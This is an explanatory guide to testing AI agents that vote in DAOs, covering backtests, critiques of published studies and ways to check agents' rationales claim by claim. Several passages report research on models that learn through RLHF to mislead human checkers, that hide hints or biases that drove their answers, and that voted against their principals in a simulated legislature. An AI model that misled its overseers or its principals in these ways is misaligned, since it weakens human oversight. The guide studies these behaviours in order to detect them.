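An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. Before the agent examines a proposal, the chance of a flaw is 2%. Afterwards, it is 7.5% if the agent flags the proposal and 0.5% if it doesn't. Whether that should change the vote depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If approving a flawed upgrade does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the agent should be at least 99% sure that an upgrade is sound before voting yes. It would reject the flagged upgrades and approve the others. If a wrong yes does only nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%, and the agent should still approve a flagged proposal, which has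 a 92.5% chance of being sound. In either case, it is sensible to have a person review the alarm first if there is time.

This agent would fail the collateral test in the specification described earlier, which allows an agent to approve at most 5% of unsound proposals. If it rejects every proposal it flags, it approves two of the ten flawed ones, or 20%, and 24 of the 30 sound ones, which just meets the 80% requirement.

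Ten flawed proposals are also too few to show that any agent meets the 5% limit. An agent that misses one flaw in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To be reasonably confident that an agent misses fewer than 5%, the DAO would need it to catch 59 in a row, because an agent with a true miss rate of 5% would do that only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). Writing and checking that many realistic flaws would be expensive, so a DAO with a limited budget should start with the type of proposal where a mistaken yes vote could do the most damage.

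## Comparing the agent's votes with votes people cast

Realistic flaws take a lot of work to write, but a DAO's past proposals provide plenty of ready-made test items, along with a public record of how everybody voted. In a backtest, the agent votes on old proposals and an assessor compares its votes with the recorded ones. Most agents will agree with most of the record, and it is hard to work out how much that agreement shows about their competence.

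### Running a backtest

1. Choose the proposals by a fixed rule, such as every proposal from the last twelve months, so that nobody can leave out the awkward ones.
2. Rebuild what a voter could have read on a chosen date, and remove everything later.
3. Run the complete agent on every proposal several times, resetting its memory before each run, and store all its votes and abstentions.
4. Score some simple rules, such as always voting yes, on the same proposals.
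5. Report contested proposals separately. State the cut-off that defines them, how many there were and how uncertain the result is.

Removing later information takes the most work. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) says it can reach the agent through the model's training or through documents the agent looks up. The first route is the contamination problem again. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains how it inflates scores on questions settled before the model's training ended, so proposals decided well after that date are safer. The assessor has more control over documents. An agent voting again on Aave's rsETH proposal, for example, shouldn't be able to search today's forum, where members complain about the loss, or open the voting page, which shows the result. It needs copies of the forum thread, prices and earlier votes as they stood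 at the time of the original vote.

Repeated runs are necessary because an agent's individual votes can change while its overall score stays steady, as can also happen when an operator updates the agent. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model twice recommended a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents. Only 85% got the same recommendation both times, yet each party's share of the recommendations hardly changed.

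### Why always voting yes is hard to beat

An agent that votes yes on every proposal without reading it will match the outcome of every proposal that passes. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) cites research by Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues in which DAOs on three early platforms accepted between about 75% and 90% of proposals. Such an agent would have matched the outcomes of those votes at the same rates.

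They also cite a finding by Messias and colleagues that the average proposal at Compound received 88.6% of votes in favour. This puts a floor under the always-yes score. A proposal without a majority has at most 50% of votes in favour, so if *m* is the average support and *f* is the fraction of proposals without a majority,

$$m \le (1-f) + 0.5f, \quad \text{so} \quad f \le 2(1-m)$$

At Compound, the majority voted against at most 22.8% of proposals, so always voting yes would have matched the majority at least 77% of the time. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports average approval of about 96.8% in DAOs on another blockchain, the Internet Computer. If that average counts every proposal equally, always voting yes would have matched the majority there at least 93.6% of the time.

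Votes are one-sided partly because proposers test their ideas in forums and drop the unpopular ones before a formal vote. Voters also tend to choose what the proposer chose. Balietti and colleagues analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot, a website where many DAOs hold votes without recording each one on a blockchain. The option the proposer voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. Approving options had an advantage of 27.1 points, and options listed first had an advantage of 7.7 points over those listed second.

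Some of the author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing those tokens cut the advantage from 45.6 to 29.7 points, so about two thirds of it came from other voters. Those voters may have trusted the author to know best, or followed an early lead, since Snapshot normally shows the running tally and authors often vote first. Authors may also back options that were going to win anyway. Balietti and colleagues can't separate these explanations, but they warn against automatically reading a lopsided result as broad consensus.

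A backtest should therefore also score copying the author's vote and picking the first option on the list. Picking the first option is useful for proposals with several options, where "always yes" may not mean anything. In the largest financial DAOs, the author's advantage was 27 to 33 points and the advantage of approving options was 45 to 52, so always voting yes is probably harder to beat there than copying the author.

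Here is an invented example of a DAO that passed 180 of 200 proposals.

| | Matches on 180 passed | Matches on 20 rejected | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 180 | 0 | 90% |
| Agent | 178 | 7 | 92.5% |

The agent achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over the simple rule, since (92.5 − 90) ÷ (100 − 90) = 0.25. But it differs from the rule only when it votes no, which it did nine times. Seven of those votes matched the outcome, and coin flips would match at least seven of nine about 9% of the time. The agent also approved 13 of the 20 proposals that voters rejected, which should concern a holder who relies on it to catch bad proposals.

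### What DAO-AI found

Capponi and colleagues ran a much larger backtest for their *DAO-AI* study, published in October 2025. Their agent used GPT-4o mini, which is now outdated, and voted on 3,382 proposals from eight DAOs.

The agent's tools supplied the proposal and its options, the votes cast, similar past proposals, market data, and forum comments with an estimate of their sentiment. Another tool summarised how the voting had unfolded, including how often each option led in each quarter of the voting period. The agent was prompted to treat the tally as only one piece of evidence and to choose independently. It also had to check whether prices or deposits had fallen after similar proposals, and to treat any fall as a failure.

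The researchers measured how often the agent chose the winning option. They also calculated the share of voting power, and the share of individual voters, behind the option the agent chose.

The agent matched 92.5% of outcomes, while the average human voter matched 76.6%. On an average proposal, about 91% of voters, holding about 91% of voting power, voted the same way as the agent. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent mirrors collective decisions more reliably than the average participant, which they say supports its potential as a "representative".

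The results look less impressive when broken down by type of proposal. The last two rows below are averages of the others, weighted by number of proposals.

| Type of proposal | Number | People | Agent | Agent's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, proposes a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% | 4.8 |
| Yes or no, no change proposed | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% | 2.5 |
| Several options, proposes a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% | 5.8 |
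| Several options, no change proposed | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% | −6.4 |
| All except the first row | 829 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 3.2 |
| All | 3,382 | 88.1% | 92.5% | 4.4 |

About 75% of the proposals were yes-or-no questions about making a change, and the agent matched 99.1% of those outcomes. Always voting yes would have done equally well if the same share of them passed. Capponi and colleagues don't give the pass rate or a score for always voting yes, so readers can't tell how much reading the proposals helped the agent. On the remaining proposals, the agent matched about 72% of outcomes, only slightly more than people did.

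### Why the average voter scored so low

People score 88.1% overall in the table, compared with 76.6% in the headline comparison. For the headline figure, the researchers calculated how often each person who had voted at least five times picked the winner, then averaged those rates, so somebody with five votes counts as much as somebody with 500. The human figures in the table appear to be averages over proposals instead, and on that basis the agent's lead falls from 15.9 points to 4.4.

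The average over proposals and the average over voters can be very different if many people vote only on controversial proposals. Suppose a DAO votes on 45 routine proposals and five contested ones. Ten regulars vote on everything and always back the winner on the routine proposals. Another 90 people vote only on the contested proposals, where 55% of each group's votes go to the winner. The average over proposals is 95.5%, but the average over voters is about 59% because most voters took part only in the contested votes. An agent that matched every routine outcome and no contested ones would score 90% and appear to beat the average voter by 31 points.

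Comparing an agent with the average voter also favours any agent that picks the popular side. If every proposal passes with 80% of voters in favour, the average voter backs the winning side 80% of the time, while an agent that always votes yes does so 100% of the time. This is true however well the voters understood the proposals.

Capponi and colleagues also report a mean score of 91.2% for the agent and 90.8% for people, with medians of 99% and 96%. But they give the same figures, 90.8% and 96%, for the average and median share of voters who agreed with the agent. The scores reported for people may therefore be mislabelled results for the agent.

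### Close votes, and votes cast before the tally

A proposal counts as contested in the study if the winning side had no more than 60% of the voting power. Only 156 proposals met this test, and the agent matched 54.2% of their outcomes. An agent could match none of these and still match up to 95.4% of all outcomes, so readers can infer almost nothing about close votes from the overall score.

On the 118 contested yes-or-no proposals, agreement was 58.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 67%. That range includes both the 50% expected from guessing and agreement on two out of three proposals. Agreement was 42.1% on the 38 contested proposals with several options, where guessing would usually score less than 50%.

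Capponi and colleagues describe the contested results as a conservative lower bound and say that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters, but they give no human score for these 156 proposals. They also report that the agent agreed with 66.8% of individual voters but only 45.3% of voting power, and suggest that it tends to stay closer to the majority of people than to coalitions of large holders. Some communities might welcome that tendency, but it doesn't show that the agent was right.

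It is also unclear which votes are in this set. The leading side's average share is given as 37.4%, but the winner of a straight yes-or-no vote has at least 50%. Even if the winners of the other 38 proposals had received no votes, the average would be at least 37.8%. Abstentions or missing data might explain the discrepancy, in which case some of the 156 may not have been close.

The researchers also ran the agent when each proposal was created, without the discussion or the tally. It matched 91.7% of outcomes at that point and 92.5% at the end of voting. Its choice changed on 134 proposals, or about 4%, which added about 26 matches overall. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't just copying the leading side. Capponi and colleagues take it as a sign that the agent's policy generalises well and that later information helps it refine its judgement. However, an agent that always voted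 yes wouldn't need a tally either, and GPT-4o mini could have learned some of the outcomes in training.

### Prices after the vote

Matching the community's votes is only useful if the community is right, so Capponi and colleagues also recorded whether the price of the DAO's token rose and whether people deposited more assets in its services, using the three days either side of each decision.

Weighting the published figures by the number of proposals shows that prices rose after about 46.8% of the decisions the agent supported and 46.0% of those the DAOs made. Deposits rose after 50.5% of the agent's choices and 50.4% of the DAOs' decisions. The one large difference was in the 71 proposals with several options and no proposed change, where prices rose after only 32.0% of the agent's choices, against 47.1% of the DAOs' decisions.

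The researchers take these results to indicate that the agent's voting logic is "economically valid rather than random or purely mimetic". This seems too strong. Both sets of results are close to a coin flip. They are also bound to be close to each other, because the agent and the DAO made the same choice on 92.5% of proposals. Any difference in skill would have to show up in the other 255 or so, where the DAO did what the agent had advised against. The price afterwards reflects the market's response to the DAO's choice, and nobody knows how the market would have responded to the agent's.

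In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) used a better test of voting skill at US companies. They trained statistical models, rather than a chatbot, to predict how a company's share price would move over three days if a proposal passed and if it failed. The system then recommended the outcome with the higher prediction. It learned only from earlier votes, and the final test covered 2020 to 2024.

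The researchers used only proposals whose support was within 20 percentage points of the threshold for passing, since investors have usually priced in the result of a one-sided vote. They also repeated the comparison with much narrower margins. When a vote is very close, luck largely determines which side wins, so the votes that went the system's way should otherwise resemble those that didn't.

Outcomes matched the recommendations only 53.4% of the time, about the same as DAO-AI's score on contested proposals. But when they did match, share returns were about one percentage point higher on average, after adjusting for market movements. In a backtest that measured only agreement, the system would have looked little better than chance.

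A single DAO would struggle to repeat this, because DAO-AI found only 156 contested votes across eight organisations, and a token's price can move for many reasons in three days. Members may also want things that don't raise the price. Bakker and colleagues treat their recommendations as a benchmark for maximising a company's value, and don't tell shareholders to follow them.

### Matching one person's votes

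A backtest can also compare an agent with the person it represents. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Mayhew and Fleming, 2026) describes a test in Andrew Hall's class at Stanford. Thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later be used to test AI agents. They then explained their views to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and the software added their explanations to the agent's prompt.

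On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes, and two matched all ten. Hall and colleagues call the average "hardly impressive, but a little better than random". If all 30 agents took part, they matched 186 of 300 votes. Treating those votes as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 67%, so the agents probably learned something.

The researchers put the chance of two perfect scores from coin flipping at about 1 in 4,600, which fits a class of about 22 agents. With 30 agents, it would be about 1 in 2,500. But the average agent did better than a coin. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, the chance of at least two perfect scores in a class of 30 would be about 1 in 38. This is unusual enough to suggest that some agents had a better chance than others, though perhaps only because their students were easier to predict, as a student who supported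 all ten proposals would be.

Coin flipping is also too easy a baseline. A better one is to ignore what the student said and vote with the majority of the class. If the class had split 70 to 30 on every proposal, this rule would have matched 70% of votes and beaten the personalised agents. Hall and colleagues don't report this rule's score, so the test can't show whether the interviews helped the agents learn about individuals or just about Stanford students.

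Two students had perfect agents. One noticed that her agent's questions kept returning to topics she had already covered, so she asked it for ten questions it predicted she would find difficult. The other told his agent to argue with him. These are sensible ways to find out what somebody thinks, but they produced the best two results in a class that used many different methods, and the researchers say they need repeated tests to see whether the strategies keep working.

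People can also disagree with themselves. Hall and colleagues found that they weren't sure what they thought on many issues. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses a dataset in which 2,058 people answered the same questions again later, which can show how consistent they are. A DAO could measure this on a small scale by asking holders to vote again after a month.

Suppose a holder gives the same answer 80% of the time. If each answer reflects the holder's settled view with probability *q*, then

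$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.8$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.89. Even an agent that knew the holder's settled views perfectly would match only about 89% of the recorded votes. A score of 80% would then be much better than it looks.

Good average accuracy can also hide a shared agent's poor representation of some of its users. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how real survey respondents had voted in three US presidential elections. The models predicted about 85% of the votes correctly, but their estimates of a demographic group's vote share could be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. This happens when most of the mistakes about a group favour the same candidate.

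Running the models several times and taking the majority answer did not fix this, because a mistake made in every run is also in the majority answer. Instructing the models to be fair didn't help either, and could double the error for a group. A DAO should therefore report results separately for groups such as small holders, large holders and borrowers, since an agent could match 85% of votes overall while consistently voting for more risk than small holders want.

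An agent that matches its principal's votes when tested alone may vote differently once it deals with other agents. A week later, Hall's students put their agents into a simulated legislature, where the agents could bargain over three divisive proposals and buy each other's votes with tokens. One agent voted against its student on every proposal, and another switched sides on the issue its student cared about most. Neither gave a clear reason. An agent that will negotiate with others needs information about how strongly its principal holds each view, which a list of yes-or-no answers doesn't contain.

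### What agreement measures

Agreement with a community's decisions measures conformity. It can help find faults, because an agent that disagrees with a third of routine decisions may well have a broken data feed or be submitting its votes the wrong way round. But tuning an agent to agree more often pushes it towards approving everything. Low and Duys noticed a similar problem on Habermolt, where agents ranked statements that a group might accept. When agreement was the target, the process tended to favour bland statements that nobody objected to.

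How often an agent agrees with a holder's own votes measures its fidelity to that holder, provided the holder voted without seeing the agent's answer. Fulay and colleagues note that research on AI representatives typically treats people's stated preferences as the correct answers. That standard is fair to an agent meant to mirror its principal, but not to a trustee. Agreement can also measure fidelity to an adviser. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall describes getting a model to agree with ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, on over 90% of 35 proposals. The result shows that the model could apply ISS's policy, but not whether the policy was good.

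The best test of the agent's skill is the set of proposals on which it and the community disagree. An assessor could take 60 of these proposals and ask independent reviewers which side was right, without telling them how anyone voted. If the reviewers chose the agent's side on 40, its success rate would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 77%. That would be reasonable evidence that the agent adds something to the community's judgement, at least on the kinds of proposal where they differ.

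The reviewers should also get a sample of proposals on which the agent and the community agreed, because both may have been wrong. Compound's voters approved the faulty Proposal 62 with no votes against, so an agent that missed the bug would have matched the outcome.

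## Reading the agent's explanations without being misled by good prose

Reviewers deciding whether an agent or its community was right will want to read the rationale the agent published with its vote. They should read it carefully, because a language model's polished prose is no sign of a good vote. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which accurately represents how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation can still be wrong. If an agent votes yes because it misread a budget, describing that reasoning accurately does not make the vote any better. A reviewer therefore needs to check both whether the stated reasons are true and whether they produced the vote.

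### How explanations affect trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how well people can judge a model from its explanations. In it, 301 people in the United States estimated how likely a model's answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated, and they answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly.

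The researchers calculated how often confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' normal explanations scored about 59% or 60%, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers couldn't get from the explanations.

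The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. People trusted long ones, typically 64 to 115 words, more than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and trusted a bare statement of confidence least. But the extra length did not help them spot errors. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference too small to mean much.

Newer work also suggests explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which some participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

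Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, offer a measure of whether explanations help readers catch errors. They sort a model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without an explanation. They then calculate how often raters who see the explanation judge the answers in each group correctly, and average the four results:

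$$v = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, accepted}} + v_{\text{right, rejected}} + v_{\text{wrong, accepted}} + v_{\text{wrong, rejected}}\right)$$

"Accepted" and "rejected" refer to the judgement made without the explanation. A rater who accepts everything scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, so *v* is 0.5 however accurate the model is. The measure would suit a DAO because most proposals pass there, and a reader who always agrees with the agent can look perceptive.

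In a small test of the method, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-level maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the explanation. The difference is too small to show that the explanations did harm, but they didn't help much. In a larger comparison of seven models, which used AI raters, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest values of *v*.

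### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train models to produce answers that people rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls human approval "a flawed proxy" for good behaviour, and says the training can lead to answers that pander to users or are hard to check. If the rater can't see the error in a persuasive wrong answer, it may earn as much reward as a right one.

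The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the passages, they used two reward systems, one based on general human preferences and another built for the task. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. These checkers accepted wrong answers much more often after the models were trained than before.

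| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but they invented more believable evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the model that awarded the rewards never received the passage. When they repeated the original training, the resulting models each picked a single option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

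Chandna and colleagues then used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, so the model was learning to answer correctly. They repeated only the version with the general reward and did not rerun the human study. The original researchers told them that the limit on what the models saw was deliberate, because human reviewers also work with limited information.

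The critique is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training has effects as large as those in the table. But a DAO could easily recreate the faulty setup. Suppose an operator adjusts an agent according to how many members "like" its rationales, and most of those members have not read the payload. They can't tell whether the agent is right, so the changes that earn the most likes may not lead to better votes.

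Zhu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they followed two publicly available models through their normal training. For one model, AI raters who saw only the answers to school maths problems accepted some that were wrong. When the raters also saw the explanations, they caught 71.7% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences between answers, and 60.2% afterwards. The researchers suggest that this training made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and removed clues to the errors.

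### When the stated reason is not the real one

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether it acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning.

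The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given before. A DAO should therefore watch for an agent that follows a prominent delegate, or its own earlier votes, and gives some other reason.

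These rates depend heavily on the test. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Reasoning models seem better than ordinary ones, which mentioned such influences less often in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025).

The published rationale is likely to be less informative than the reasoning before it. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but final answers are also much shorter and omit a lot of harmless material. Either way, a DAO should store the full reasoning with each vote if the model's provider makes it available.

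Even the full reasoning can omit an important influence. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, which resemble grant votes because the model reads an application and approves or rejects it. In one case, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision. The model described the same level of debt as a serious obstacle in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

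Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Some models were also influenced by how formally an application was written, which could easily affect grant decisions. A model might praise an applicant's "clear delivery plan" when it was mostly responding to the applicant's writing style.

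There is also good evidence that explanations contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in age. Other AI models saw the decision on one case and predicted the decision on the other, with and without the explanation. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without it and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the benefit is

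$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, it would have removed a quarter of the errors. The explanations actually removed between 11% and 37% of errors. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

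A DAO can look for this kind of inconsistency by making controlled changes to proposals. It can also compare the agent's explanations across the repeated runs that test whether its vote is steady, since explanations can vary between runs too (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). If the agent always votes yes but gives a different main reason each time, none of those reasons is good evidence of why it votes yes. The DAO can't yet rely on model developers' test results instead. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), published in November, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

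### How models change people's views on policy

Members can often read an agent's rationale while a vote is still open, so it may influence how they vote. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied this kind of influence with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals with a model, and the rest talked to one about travel. All of them gave their views on the proposals before and after the conversation.

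About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The average change on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.94 points for questions about US politics and 1.30 for questions about AI chatbots, though some of this is probably the ordinary variation from asking people twice.

Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of four deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Across the proposals, the conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, though the conversations about travel did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' influence is broadly beneficial, since people generally regard deliberation as a legitimate way to change minds.

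This is a reasonable reading, but unlike the deliberative polls, the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers suggest that the models' replies may have matched what people wanted to hear, but they did not test this. All the participants were American, and a deliberative poll can't show which policy is correct.

For a DAO, the most useful finding may be that participants' opinions of a conversation indicated little about its effect on them. They rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most measures, including how compelling it was, yet all six models changed views by similar amounts. Asking members whether they found a rationale persuasive would therefore be a poor way to measure its influence. The models in this experiment were acting as discussion partners, whereas a delegate writes a rationale to argue for a vote it has already chosen.

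### Checking a rationale claim by claim

Rewriting an explanation more clearly does not make its errors easier to find. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, simpler language and a more professional style, with inconsistent results. For factual questions, they also split the explanation into separate claims, had a stronger model check each one, and marked the doubtful ones in the text. This improved *v* by 0.026 to 0.086 in all six comparisons. A DAO can do something similar with two people, an editor who sees the rationale and a reviewer who does not.

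1. The reviewer reads the proposal and its forum thread, and writes down the strongest argument on each side.
2. The editor splits the rationale into short factual claims and removes the agent's name, its vote and any persuasive language.
3. The editor marks, in a private copy, each claim on which the vote depends. The test is whether the vote would still make sense if the claim were false.
4. The editor mixes the claims with some from delegates who voted the other way, so that the list doesn't reveal the agent's vote.
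5. The reviewer checks every claim against a source that the agent did not write, such as the payload or the treasury's accounts, and records it as confirmed, false or impossible to check.
6. The reviewer decides how to vote using only the confirmed claims. The editor then compares this with the agent's vote, and checks whether the rationale answered the strongest argument against it.

The DAO should report errors in the marked claims separately, because an overall accuracy rate can hide them. A rationale with nine correct statements about a team's history and one false statement about its price is 90% accurate, but the vote may depend entirely on the price.

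Asking the agent to cite a source for each claim makes the reviewer's work quicker and may also help ordinary readers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. The reviewer still has to open each source, because a model can cite a real document that does not support its claim.

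A rationale with seven claims takes more than an hour to check at ten minutes a claim. A DAO could check every rationale on its largest proposals and a random sample of the rest. If 30 randomly chosen rationales contain no errors in their marked claims, the DAO can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the agent's rationales has such an error (0.9³⁰ is about 4%).

### A good rationale with a false treasury figure

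Imagine a DAO whose members have decided always to keep two years' spending in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value against the dollar. Its agent publishes this rationale:

> This proposal would fund eight engineers for a year at a cost of $2.4 million. The team completed both of its previous grants on time. Some members have raised fair concerns about the price, but it is in line with what similar teams charge. The treasury holds $48 million in stablecoins, so the grant would use only 5% of our reserves. At the current spending rate of $4 million a year, we would still have more than eleven years of funding. The benefits justify this modest cost, and I vote yes.

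The explanation is clear and specific, and it addresses an objection. The calculations are also right, since 2.4 ÷ 48 is 5% and (48 − 2.4) ÷ 4 is 11.4. The reviewer finds the problem only by opening the treasury's accounts.

| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grant pays for eight engineers for a year | Application | Confirmed |
| The team completed two grants on time | Milestone reports | Confirmed |
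| The price is in line with similar teams | Three other budgets | Confirmed |
| The DAO spends $4 million a year | Last four quarterly reports | Confirmed |
| **The treasury holds $48 million in stablecoins** | Treasury accounts on the day of the vote | False: it holds $9 million, plus $39 million of the DAO's own token |
| The grant would use 5% of reserves | Calculation | False: about 27% |
| More than eleven years of funding would remain | Calculation | False: about 20 months |

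The vote depends on the claim in bold. The members' rule requires $8 million in stablecoins, and the grant would leave $6.6 million. The DAO could try to sell some of its own tokens, but a large sale might push down their price. Given the confirmed facts, the agent should have voted no, or the team could have asked for up to $1 million.

In its rationale, the agent also responds to members' complaints about the price, which was easy to defend, but not to the strongest argument in the forum, which was that the grant would break the reserve rule. A reader who sees the agent respond politely to one criticism may assume that it has considered the others.

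The likely cause is a data feed that labelled the treasury's entire value as stablecoins. The operator needs to correct the feed, since telling the agent to write more careful explanations would not fix the error. The DAO should also check the agent's other recent votes for the same mistake.

### Using AI graders

Language models can mark rationales as well as exam answers, and can mark far more of them than people can. Zhu and colleagues compared three AI graders with their undergraduates. When both saw the explanations, agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. As with exam marking, a person should check any result that matters.

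Graders also rely heavily on the explanation they are supposed to be checking. Without time to reason, they judged 55% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 84.8% when they also saw the explanation. This helps when the explanation is sound, but a grader that received only the treasury rationale would find nothing wrong with its arithmetic, so it needs the accounts too. The reward model that never received the passages had much the same problem.

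Different graders can also reach very different results on the same material. Young used two graders, Claude Sonnet 4 and a keyword search followed by a panel of three models. Claude found that models had acknowledged a professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, while the other system found 97.3%. The gap is probably mainly because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The rankings changed too, with Qwen3.5-27B coming first of the 12 models under one system and seventh under the other. A DAO therefore needs to tell the grader exactly what counts as a pass, and use the same grader for every agent it compares.

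Other well-known risks are that a grader prefers the first rationale it reads, the longest one, or one written by a model like itself. The DAO can reverse the order, compare rationales of similar length and use a grader from a different developer.

The DAO should also test the grader before relying on it. An assessor could take 20 rationales that people have already checked and write two new versions of each. The first would have better prose and the same facts, and the second would have the same prose but a false figure in a claim that decides the vote. A good grader would give the first version the same score as the original and fail the second. If better prose raises the score, the DAO should give the grader only the editor's list of claims.

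## Changing a proposal to see whether the vote follows the facts

Checking a rationale against its sources shows whether the stated reasons are true, but not whether the agent voted because of them. A perturbation test examines this more directly by making controlled changes to the facts in a proposal and checking whether the vote changes when, and only when, it should.

A DAO that must keep $8 million in stablecoins and holds $9 million can afford a grant of $900,000 but not one of $1.4 million. An agent that approves both isn't applying the reserve rule, however well it writes about reserves. An agent that approves the smaller grant but rejects it after somebody rewrites the application in plainer words has the opposite fault, because its vote depends on wording that shouldn't matter.

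### Harmless and decisive edits

The test needs edits of both kinds. These examples all start from a sound proposal that deserves a yes.

| Edit | Example | Right vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Say the same thing in plainer words | Yes |
| Option order | List "against" before "for" | Yes |
| Length | Cut a paragraph that repeats the summary | Yes |
| Author's name | Replace a well-known delegate with an unknown member | Yes |
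| Budget | Raise the request from $900,000 to $1.4 million | No |
| Collateral limit | Raise the loan limit from 75% to 84% | No |
| Payload | Pay ten times the amount promised in the text | No |

If forced sales begin when a loan reaches 85% of the collateral's value, someone who has borrowed the maximum can withstand a price fall of 11.8% before the collateral edit but only 1.2% after it. Changing the author's name doesn't affect the merits of a proposal only if the author's record is irrelevant. For a grant proposal, the assessor should change only the name and keep the team's history the same.

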